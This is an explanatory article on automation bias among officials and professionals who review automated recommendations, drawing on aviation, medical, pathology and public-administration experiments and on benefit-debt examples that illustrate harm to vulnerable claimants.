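# Automation bias and the people most harmed by automated decisions

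## What are automation bias and automated adjudication?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aircraft crews. It is now also a concern in government, where officials increasingly work with software that scores or flags cases or recommends decisions. Automated adjudication is the use of such a system to decide, wholly or partly, a person's claim, right or duty, such as whether they keep a disability benefit, owe money to the tax office or may enter a country.

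Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office opens the file of a woman who works part-time. The screen shows "likely overpaid" beside €1,400, a figure that a program calculated by comparing her claim with her employer's tax return. A payslip in the file shows that the employer entered two months' wages under one month, so she was not overpaid. But the caseworker has thirty more files to close that day and confirms the debt.

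The woman now faces a wrongful adverse decision, meaning a refusal, cut, debt or accusation that the facts or the law do not support. The caseworker was the reviewer, the person who must confirm, change or reject the automated output, and cancelling the debt would have been an override.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments with simulated flight tasks and written scenarios, Skitka distinguishes two errors that automation bias can lead to. The caseworker made a commission error, which means following an automated recommendation that is wrong. Skitka's definition covers people who never check the recommendation against other evidence and people who follow it despite having contrary evidence in front of them. The caseworker may have left the payslip unopened, or may have read it and trusted the program more. An instruction to open every attachment would help only in the first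 case.

An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Suppose the office has underpaid another claimant for a year, but the program is designed to find overpayments and flags nothing. The caseworker sees no alert and closes the file. Nobody has accused this claimant of anything, so the loss may never be discovered.

In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) connect the two errors to two functions of software, alerting and recommending. People make omission errors when they wait for an alert that does not come, and they make commission errors when they follow a bad recommendation. A program that flags some files and leaves the rest unmarked can lead to both errors.

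People are often right to follow a computer's advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. Automation bias is a fault in how a person reaches a decision, so it can be present even when the decision is right. For example, a caseworker who confirms every flag without reading it will be right exactly as often as the program is.

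### Related terms

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review of medical uses, reports that clinicians are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and near the end of a shift. Researchers disagree on whether complacency is a separate phenomenon. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. Romeo and Conti (2025) use the two terms interchangeably in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, their review of 35 studies. The distinction is still useful in a benefits office. A caseworker who has stopped looking at unflagged files is complacent, while one who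 studies a flagged file attentively but gives the flag more weight than the payslip shows automation bias.

People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject automated advice that is correct or that they would accept from a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave participants real business students' application data and asked them to forecast how well each student had done. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had already seen the model perform, including its mistakes, chose it less often, even if they had also seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

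*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) contrasts algorithm aversion with algorithm appreciation, in which people follow identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm. Both attitudes depend on context, so they can occur in the same office. Aversion harms claimants too, because a caseworker who has stopped trusting the program will also ignore a correct notice that the office owes somebody money.

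Algorithmic bias, by contrast, is a fault in the system's output, which is skewed against some people before any reviewer sees it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort its applications. The school used its own past admissions as the standard for good decisions. Its selectors had apparently disfavoured women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the pattern.

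A skewed output harms people when nobody corrects it. Kazim and Tomlinson describe how a system can leave out a relevant factor, or count an irrelevant one, when it produces a risk score, and how the official who relies on the score then repeats the mistake. Suppose a program flags 1,000 claimants born in the country and 1,000 born abroad, and wrongly flags 50 of the first group and 150 of the second. If reviewers correct four in five wrong flags, 10 locally born people and 30 people born abroad end up with a false debt. If they correct only one in five, the numbers are 40 and 120. The program produces the three-to-one ratio, but the reviewers' deference adds 120 false debts, 90 of them for people born abroad. The ratio gets worse if reviewers more readily follow flags that fit a stereotype, which researchers call selective adherence.

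An accurate output can also lead to a bad decision. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of an official who bases the whole decision on one relevant piece of information supplied by a system. Officials may also use an output for a decision it was not designed to inform. For instance, a score that predicts which files need a second look is poor evidence that a particular claimant owes money.

### From decision support to full automation

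Engineers often describe the division of labour between people and machines with a scale of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out one version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At the lowest level, a person does everything without a computer. At the second, the computer offers a full set of alternatives. Higher levels leave less and less to the person.

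Most of the relevant cases begin with decision support, in which a system recommends or scores and a person formally decides. The payslip case is one example. In a more automated office, the debt would take effect automatically unless a reviewer objected within, say, a week. Under full automation, the program would send the claimant the notice before any official had seen the file.

Triage is hard to place on this range. Kazim and Tomlinson note that automated systems increasingly sort cases into streams, and that the stream determines what kind of human judgement a case gets. An official may sign every decision but look closely only at the files the software has marked for close attention. The formal division of labour can mislead in another way. Romeo and Conti list four stages of handling information: acquiring it, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying out the action. In the payslip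 case, the program had gathered the tax return, compared it with the claim and proposed the debt before the caseworker opened the file.

Strictly, automation bias requires a person who could have disagreed, which means someone with access to the evidence, enough time to read it and the authority to depart from the output. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people often "rubber stamp" a prepared decision for lack of time, context or skills. If the caseworker's screen had not shown the payslip, or if the software had refused any change to the sum, then confirming the debt would not have been the caseworker's bias, and the fault would have lain with whoever arranged the job. Real offices fall somewhere in between, as when a caseworker has thirty files to review in an afternoon. A high rate of confirmed recommendations therefore proves little by itself, because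 an excellent system, deferential reviewers or reviewers with no real choice would each produce one.

A fully automated decision has no reviewer, so automation bias cannot occur at the moment of decision. It can occur earlier, among the people who chose and designed the system, and later, among those who supervise it or hear complaints. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that an AI system decides only because an organisation gave it the task, often after other people had made many of the important design choices. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that organisations, as well as individuals, may favour a system's output despite contradictory information.

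In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is overreliance, from disuse, which is neglect. They also described "abuse", in which designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving people with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. A manager can abuse automation in this sense without deferring to it, since he may cut reviewers purely to save money while knowing the program's limits. Abuse becomes automation bias when the manager takes the output as proof that the system works, for example by counting flagged overpayments as detected fraud without having anyone read a sample of the files. An appeals officer makes a similar mistake by checking a disputed debt against the same program's output.

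Legal rules often make a simpler distinction, based on whether a human is involved. Ruschemeier (2023) argues that the law covers fully automated decisions but misses those in which a human takes part at any stage. Yet decision support in benefits or education affects more people because it is widely used, which Ruschemeier calls a leverage effect. A faulty score can harm people at every office that uses it, whereas a careless caseworker harms only the people whose cases they handle.

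### What makes someone vulnerable

A person's vulnerability to automated decisions depends on how exposed they are to such systems, how severe the loss would be, and how able they are to contest a wrong decision.

People's exposure to automated decisions depends partly on whether they have an alternative. A customer who dislikes a bank's credit scoring can try another bank, but, as AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithmic administration* observes, nobody can choose a different public administration. People who depend on the state for income, housing or residence also encounter its systems more often than people who only file a tax return. The harm an error does depends on how much money a person has in reserve. A false debt of €1,400 is an irritation for a household with savings, which will probably get a refund, but someone with €50 left at the end of the month may be unable to pay the rent and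 could be evicted before a refund arrives half a year later.

Contesting a decision takes more than a formal right of appeal. The woman in the payslip case would have to learn where the figure came from, find her own copy of the payslip, understand the letter, meet the deadline and perhaps give up a morning's wages. The office may not be much help. AlgorithmWatch reports that a caseworker could only tell French welfare recipients that "there's nothing you can do, it's the algorithm's fault". The organisation writes that migrants and refugees usually lack the means to defend themselves and face other practical hurdles.

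All three parts depend on the situation, so vulnerability is not a fixed trait of a group. If the woman is a bookkeeper, she may spot the employer's mistake in ten minutes and have the debt cancelled within the week. If she is ill and living on a disability benefit two years later, she could be exposed to several systems at once, with no savings and little energy for letters. A disabled lawyer may be better able to fight a wrong decision than a healthy young man who has just arrived in the country. The office can also make the same claimants less vulnerable by pausing recovery of a disputed debt or explaining the calculation in plain language.

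The term "vulnerable groups" is still useful for people who are more likely to suffer a wrongful decision, to be badly hurt by it or to be unable to get it corrected. Disabled people as a group claim certain benefits more often and may have higher costs, so a faulty benefit system will affect many of them and may hurt them more. But a group label is only a prediction about people's circumstances, and it can miss people who are not on any official list of protected groups, such as the recently bereaved or newly unemployed.

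### History of the term

Airlines and aviation agencies automated flight systems largely because human error had caused so many accidents. Researchers then noticed that the new aids introduced new kinds of errors. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias as the tendency to treat "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and their definition is still widely used. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one mostly serves pilots well because the instruments are usually right.

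Medical researchers took up the idea as hospitals introduced software for diagnosis and prescribing. In 2012 Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 papers from several fields and judged automation bias a fairly robust and general effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the experiment is better evidence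 of how strong automation bias can be than of how often it harms patients.

Researchers turned to public administration last. Kazim and Tomlinson identify *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, as the first paper to test for automation bias there. In its three Dutch experiments, participants were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this is because many of the participants had little experience of what algorithms can do, whereas pilots and doctors had learned to trust machines after working with reliable ones for years.

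## Why do people defer to automated output?

Long experience with reliable machines may make people more deferential, but people also defer without it. In the first experiment of the NASA report, Skitka showed that people will follow an automated aid they were introduced to half an hour earlier, even when they know that the instruments beside it are more reliable.

### A simulated cockpit

Skitka trained 80 undergraduates on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

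Half of the students also had an automated aid, which announced events on the same screen and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to another six. Skitka had warned these students that the aid was imperfect and told them that the map and gauges were always right. They could have caught any of the mistakes by glancing at another part of the screen.

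The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events, so general inattention cannot explain the difference. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for students without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, they averaged 83.03 correct responses against 71.85, a gain of about 11. On the other 12, they got about 6 fewer right than students without the aid. The aid improved the total score only because it rarely failed. If the gain and loss per event had stayed the same, it would have lowered the score once it failed on more than about one event in five. That threshold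 is rough, because students would probably have grown warier of a worse aid, and because those without an aid had no false directives to resist.

A program can therefore improve overall accuracy even when its users have a strong automation bias, and an agency that measures only its average accuracy will not notice the bias. Subtracting the losses from the gains makes sense in a simulator, where both affect the same flight. In a benefits office they affect different people, so a claimant with a false debt is no better off because the program helped a caseworker calculate eleven other people's payments correctly.

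### Effort, trust, attention and responsibility

Accepting an output usually takes less effort than checking it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables from company reports. Participants who had to flag wrong suggestions and supply the right figures let more wrong suggestions stand than those who only had to flag them. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as an example of how a preference for mental shortcuts leads to automation bias.

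Participants may also have spotted errors and let them stand to avoid more work, which is not deference to the machine. The researchers had made the "AI" suggestions by hand, and the participants were online workers with no stake in the emissions figures, so many may have just wanted to finish. Still, the same incentive exists in any office that requires a written reason for an override but not for a confirmation. The claimant gets the false debt whether the caseworker misses the mistake or notices it and lets it stand, but a shorter form would help only in the second case.

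People may also defer because they believe the machine is more likely to be right than they are. Beck and colleagues surveyed their participants' attitudes to AI a week before the task and found that these predicted performance better than any demographic factor, with sceptics catching more errors. Among Skitka's students, those who felt the aid made them more accurate also followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match).

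People can hold this belief without overestimating the machine. The students in Skitka's study guessed that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They knew that the gauges were always right, and still followed the aid when the two disagreed. So a favourable attitude towards the machine can affect what people do even when they overestimate its error rate.

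People do not always give advice more weight because it is labelled "AI". In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, cadets usually received a recommendation, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They changed it 6.5% of the time after advice from the algorithm and 6.1% after advice from the analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. They changed it nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The cadets apparently cared about the adviser's reputation for reliability, whether it was a human or an algorithm.

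A third reason people defer is that other tasks compete for their attention. Skitka's students also had to steer with a joystick, and a caseworker has thirty more files to review. But students with the aid steered no better than those without it and found the session just as demanding, so any attention the aid freed had no visible benefit elsewhere.

Time pressure has mixed effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI's estimate in view. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Under the countdown, the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate. They abandoned correct judgments equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 cases each, but their average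 error in those cases was 28 percentage points with it and 19 without. Nineteen cases are too few to settle the matter, and a countdown on each image differs from a pile of work due by the end of the day. Rosbach and colleagues also cite research that found automation bias in people with only one task, for whom the difficulty of checking the output may matter more than distraction.

Finally, a person may treat the system as responsible for the result. Skitka asked students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the map and gauges. Agreement correlated at 0.66 with following wrong directives, the strongest link to errors in the study, and at 0.44 with missing unannounced events. However, the students answered after the flights, so those who had missed several events might have said that watching for them was the aid's job to excuse their mistakes.

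Deferring to a program can be reasonable in an office. Caseworkers who cancel a debt that later proves genuine are personally responsible for the mistake, while those who confirm a false debt have followed the program like everyone else. But concern about reputation can also make people less willing to follow a machine. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* describes an experiment in which participants knew that an AI's advice was 85% accurate.

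In a 2025 paper, participants with reason to worry about how others would see them followed the advice less often and used their own answers instead, which were right only about a quarter of the time. Their overall accuracy dropped by 2.7 percentage points, to 78.2%. Whether people held responsible for a decision follow advice or override it probably depends on which would look worse to others.

### How attention declines

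In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey arranged influences like these in a sequence that starts with "complacency potential", a person's readiness to pay less attention when working with a particular system. This readiness depends partly on the system, especially how reliable and consistent it has been, and partly on the person's attitude to technology and confidence in their own ability.

A person's readiness to defer has an effect only when it combines with circumstances such as a heavy workload or fatigue. The person then begins to pay less attention to the underlying evidence. They may look at it less often, or look without thinking about what it means. A caseworker at this stage might open every payslip in the morning but only those for large cases by four o'clock.

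Failing to check automated output usually does no harm, because the output is usually right. The person knows less about the case than they would have without the system, but makes the same decision. The lapse becomes an error, of omission or commission, only when the output is wrong.

The outcome of each case then affects how carefully the person checks the next one. Each uneventful case makes them readier to skip the next check, a process that psychologists call learned carelessness. A failure makes them more watchful, but only if they find out about it. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine finds out at once, but the caseworker who confirmed the false €1,400 debt may never find out, because the claimant may pay without complaint or appeal months later to a different department. A caseworker who doesn't learn of the error can't tell that debt from a correct one, so confirming it can strengthen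 the habit of skipping checks that caused the error.

If the model is right, a more reliable system should make people worse at catching its remaining errors. Good evidence supports this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Skitka's results also fit, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives tended to follow fewer of them. An agency that improves its program should therefore expect fewer wrong outputs, but its reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

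The model is hard to disprove because it includes so many influences that almost any result could fit it. It is also hard to test by counting errors, because an error does not show where the person was looking or what they were thinking about. To learn this, researchers need a record of what people checked.

### Three routes to a commission error

The caseworker may have left the payslip unopened, trusted the program over it, or looked at it without taking it in. Skitka tried to separate the first two possibilities by giving students written scenarios that showed them the contrary evidence directly.

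In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, as Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The two sources were equally reliable overall, so people with no preference would average zero. The students averaged 0.01. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor produced averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

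Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't check, since students who had both pieces of evidence showed no general preference for the computer. That conclusion may be too strong, because the students were told how reliable each source was and had no other work to do while they decided. Caseworkers aren't told, for example, that payslips are right 90% of the time and the program 80%. The averages also hide differences between people. In the aircraft scenario, one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

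Commission errors may also come from a preference for doing something over doing nothing. In the reactor scenario, one source called for a shutdown and the other indicated that all was well. Students averaged 0.36 when the computer called for the shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, so they leaned towards whichever source called for action. Automated warnings nearly always call for action, so some apparent deference to machines may be a reaction to alarms in general. A caseworker might respond in much the same way to a colleague's note that a claim looked suspicious.

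Parasuraman and Manzey added the third route, in which people look at information without taking it in. They drew on experiments in which some people followed a wrong diagnosis even after calling up the information that contradicted it. This is hard to detect when auditing an office, because the computer will have logged that the caseworker opened the payslip.

People can also give contrary evidence some weight, but not enough. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

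weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues, using a version of this measure that always stays between 0 and 1, found an average of 0.51.

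Splitting the difference is sensible when the adviser is about as good as you are. The pathologists partly distinguished good advice from bad. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. But a weight of 0.30 is still enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. One common method of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. If the true figure in the example is 18%, the pathologist's compromise of 30% makes an unsuitable sample appear suitable, even though nobody accepted the AI's estimate blindly.

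Checking an automated answer can mislead people when the system supplies the evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant that answers medical questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw the assistant's answer, rated whether each cited source supported it and gave a final answer. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the assistant's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

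The study required these physicians to look at the evidence, but the assistant had chosen that evidence, which may have swayed them. However, the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so physicians who were already inclined to change their minds may instead have read the sources more generously. A caseworker would also be relying on preselected evidence if the screen showed the tax return that produced the flag but left the payslip in another folder.

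### How often does it happen?

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%. They counted a judgment as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25% line. In 38 of 560 assisted judgments, an expert had been correct alone but wrong after seeing wrong advice. The same 38 cases can yield very different rates depending on the total they are divided by. The rate from Chanda and colleagues' results can also vary widely.

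| Study | Errors | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 correct judgments that became wrong | all 560 assisted judgments | 7% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | the same 38 | 67 switches to the AI's side of the line | 57% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | the same 38 | 234 judgments where the AI was further from the truth than the expert | about 16% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 17 correct answers given up when the assistant was wrong | all 736 decisions | 2% |
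| Chanda and colleagues | the same 17 | 48 decisions where the physician was right and the assistant wrong | 35% |

The 7% figure includes all the judgments in which the AI was right and automation bias could do no damage. A better denominator would be the number of judgments in which the expert was right and the AI was on the wrong side of the 25% cutoff, but Rosbach and colleagues do not report it. The 234 judgments are the nearest substitute, though not an exact match, because an AI's estimate can be closer to the truth than the expert's and still fall on the wrong side of the cutoff. The 57% figure is the share of the experts' switches towards the AI that were mistakes, so an expert who switched only once, and wrongly, would score 100% despite hardly deferring at all.

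The rate across all decisions equals the share of decisions in which the person is right and the advice is wrong, multiplied by the share of those in which the person gives way. For Chanda and colleagues, that is 6.5% times 35%, or about 2%. If the assistant had created twice as many of these conflicts, the overall rate would have doubled even if the physicians gave way just as often. An agency could likewise report very little automation bias because its program is seldom wrong. The program has already been wrong about the woman with the false debt, so what matters to her is how often reviewers give way in cases like hers.

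Some of the 38 pathology cases may not involve deference. Estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and an expert who repeated the task two weeks later without AI would probably also have crossed the 25% line sometimes. The study had no control group to test this. The AI's apparent benefit also depends on the measure used. It reduced the experts' average error, but only 29 of the 67 switches to the AI's side of the line corrected a mistake.

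Chanda and colleagues do not regard their physicians' behaviour as automation bias, which they take to mean almost never resisting wrong advice. The physicians resisted wrong advice in 31 of the 48 cases and raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Most researchers use a less strict definition, under which a person can show automation bias in some cases and good judgment in others.

The West Point study also shows how much the rate of following wrong advice depends on which rounds are counted. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. In the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were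 8.3% and 18.2%. The researchers suggest that military training and education about AI explain the cadets' lower rate, but the comparison can't prove it.

The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer, and acknowledge that some may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it. The cadets' rates may also include trials in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, which gave the cadet no reason to switch. The rates rest on 516 trials, about as many as the design would produce if every easy round with an algorithm counted.

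Trials with language models provide firmer evidence that people leave good advice unused. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but the combination was not reliably better than the AI. If the doctors had accepted the good advice and rejected the bad, they should have outperformed the AI alone. Deferring too much can also do harm. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations.

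The pathologists, physicians and cadets all gave an answer before they saw any advice. This let the researchers see when people abandoned a correct judgment, but it may also have made people more willing to stand by their answers. A caseworker who opens a file already marked "likely overpaid" has no earlier answer to defend. If she confirms the debt, there may be no way to tell whether she gave up a correct judgment or never formed one.

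## Do officials defer to every recommendation or only to some?

A caseworker who opens a file marked "likely overpaid" may defer automatically, confirming the debt whoever the claimant is. She may instead show selective adherence, confirming it more readily when the claimant belongs to a group she already associates with fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc contrast these possibilities in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021), an early version of the paper on their three Dutch experiments.

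Automatic deference and selective deference can harm the same number of people but distribute the harm differently. A program might wrongly flag 100 claimants born in the country and 100 from an equally large group born abroad as owing money. Reviewers who defer automatically might correct 40 flags in each group, leaving 60 people in each with a false debt. Selective reviewers might correct 60 flags against locally born claimants but only 20 against those born abroad, leaving 40 false debts in the first group and 80 in the second, even though the program treated the groups alike. Both sets of reviewers correct 80 of the 200 flags, so a manager who looks only at the total will see no difference.

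The harm is worse if the program has learned the same stereotype from past decisions, because reviewers then check least carefully the cases it most often gets wrong. Selective adherence also benefits favoured groups, since a reviewer who doubts every flag against their members will sometimes cancel a debt that a member really owes.

### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Participants saw a numerical prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. In all three experiments, participants who were told the prediction came from an algorithm followed it no more often than those who were told it came from a human expert.

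The first experiment had 605 participants and the second 904. The second also varied the ethnic background of the teacher with the low prediction. Participants were more likely to follow the prediction when that teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the effect was about the same for algorithmic and human advice. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed no such selective adherence.

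The comparison with a human expert measures only how much more people defer to advice when it is labelled "algorithm". If 60% of participants in each group had followed the advice against the evidence, the difference would have been zero, even though most people would have disregarded the evidence. A teacher who loses a job over a bad prediction is harmed even if the school would have trusted a consultant just as much. Participants also had the contrary evidence in front of them, so the study could not detect errors that happen because people never look at such evidence. Skitka concluded that most commission errors happen this way.

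The finding of selective adherence depends on the choice of statistical test, so it needs to be replicated. If ethnicity made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the predicted direction about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.042). Most researchers count gaps in either direction, which raises the figure to about 8 times in 100 (p = 0.083), above the usual 5% limit. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had a reason to expect a gap in one direction, so the less strict test is defensible.

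The civil servants did not provide one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they may have been unusually alert to discrimination, because the third experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

This is plausible but hard to confirm, because the third experiment took place at a different time from the second and had different participants. Civil servants might have been less selective than other citizens even before the scandal, for instance because their work requires them to give reasons for decisions. To separate the two influences, researchers would need results from civil servants tested before the scandal or ordinary citizens tested after it.

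If the explanation is right, civil servants who knew little about the government's use of algorithms should have continued to treat the minority teacher worse. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc might have been able to test this with their data. They analysed respondents who were unfamiliar with such algorithms separately, but only to see whether it mattered if the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. They did not report whether the teacher's ethnicity mattered to these respondents.

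The difference between the second experiment and the civil servants' results may be due to chance. Even if the effect in the second experiment was real and exactly as large as estimated, a similar experiment with 1,345 people would fail to detect it about one time in three, even using the less strict test. The true effect is probably smaller, and so harder to detect, because results that only just pass a threshold tend to be exaggerated. The civil servants may also have guessed the purpose of a question about a minority teacher and answered more carefully than they would at work. Their result is therefore weak evidence that officials are free of selective adherence or that the scandal put an end to it.

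### Hiring and lending professionals

A larger experiment gave reviewers a financial reason to take good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment, which was run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did sums for five minutes, then played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple and chose how much to give back. They became the "applicants" for jobs and loans. Later, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. The researchers paid the professionals according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, or how much that applicant had returned.

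Of the professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, since professionals followed the two AIs equally often. They did not follow either much. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), a summary from the Commission, states that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Most of them would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation than they did by using their own judgment. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude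 that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

Even so, the advice changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men and also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. A weak influence can do a lot of damage across a large organisation, even if hardly any reviewers would think they were deferring to a machine. If an AI always prefers the man in 10,000 equally matched pairs of one man and one woman, and reviewers follow its advice 55% of the time, 5,500 men and 4,500 women get the job.

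The researchers had also asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicants they preferred. Both Germans and Italians tended to favour applicants of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues write that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit such preferences and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched them.

The professionals' own preferences may explain this pattern more simply than selective adherence does, because preferences influenced choices just as strongly among the professionals who worked without AI. Selective adherence requires the advice itself to have more influence when it fits the reviewer's beliefs. A German manager who prefers German applicants and barely looks at the AI's grades will agree with the AI whenever it recommends a German, so his record will show selective agreement even though the advice had no effect on him. The rejected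 Italian loses the job either way, but the employer needs to know which explanation is right, because a fairer AI cannot help much if the manager ignores it.

Officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment, according to a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen cited by Gaudeul and colleagues. This trust can be reasonable, since an official who has read the whole file and then sees the program reach the same conclusion has some reason to be more confident. But the agreement gives no reason for confidence if the official's judgment was based on the claimant's surname.

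### When the candidates are equally good

*No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington in which people followed biased advice far more closely. The 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, screened résumés for well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner or poorly paid ones such as housekeeper. They had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for each vacancy. Two qualified candidates were White, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In the remaining trials, participants had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, which showed which group they favoured.

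The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its bias. They based the moderate bias on tests of real language models and made the severe bias total. These are the results for the high-status jobs:

| Advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
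| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

The results in the table look much more like automatic deference than selective adherence. A common American stereotype associates white people with high-status jobs, so selective participants should have followed advice favouring white candidates for those jobs more readily than advice against them. But they followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time in both directions. For low-status jobs, they followed it 86% of the time when it fitted the stereotype and 85% when it contradicted it.

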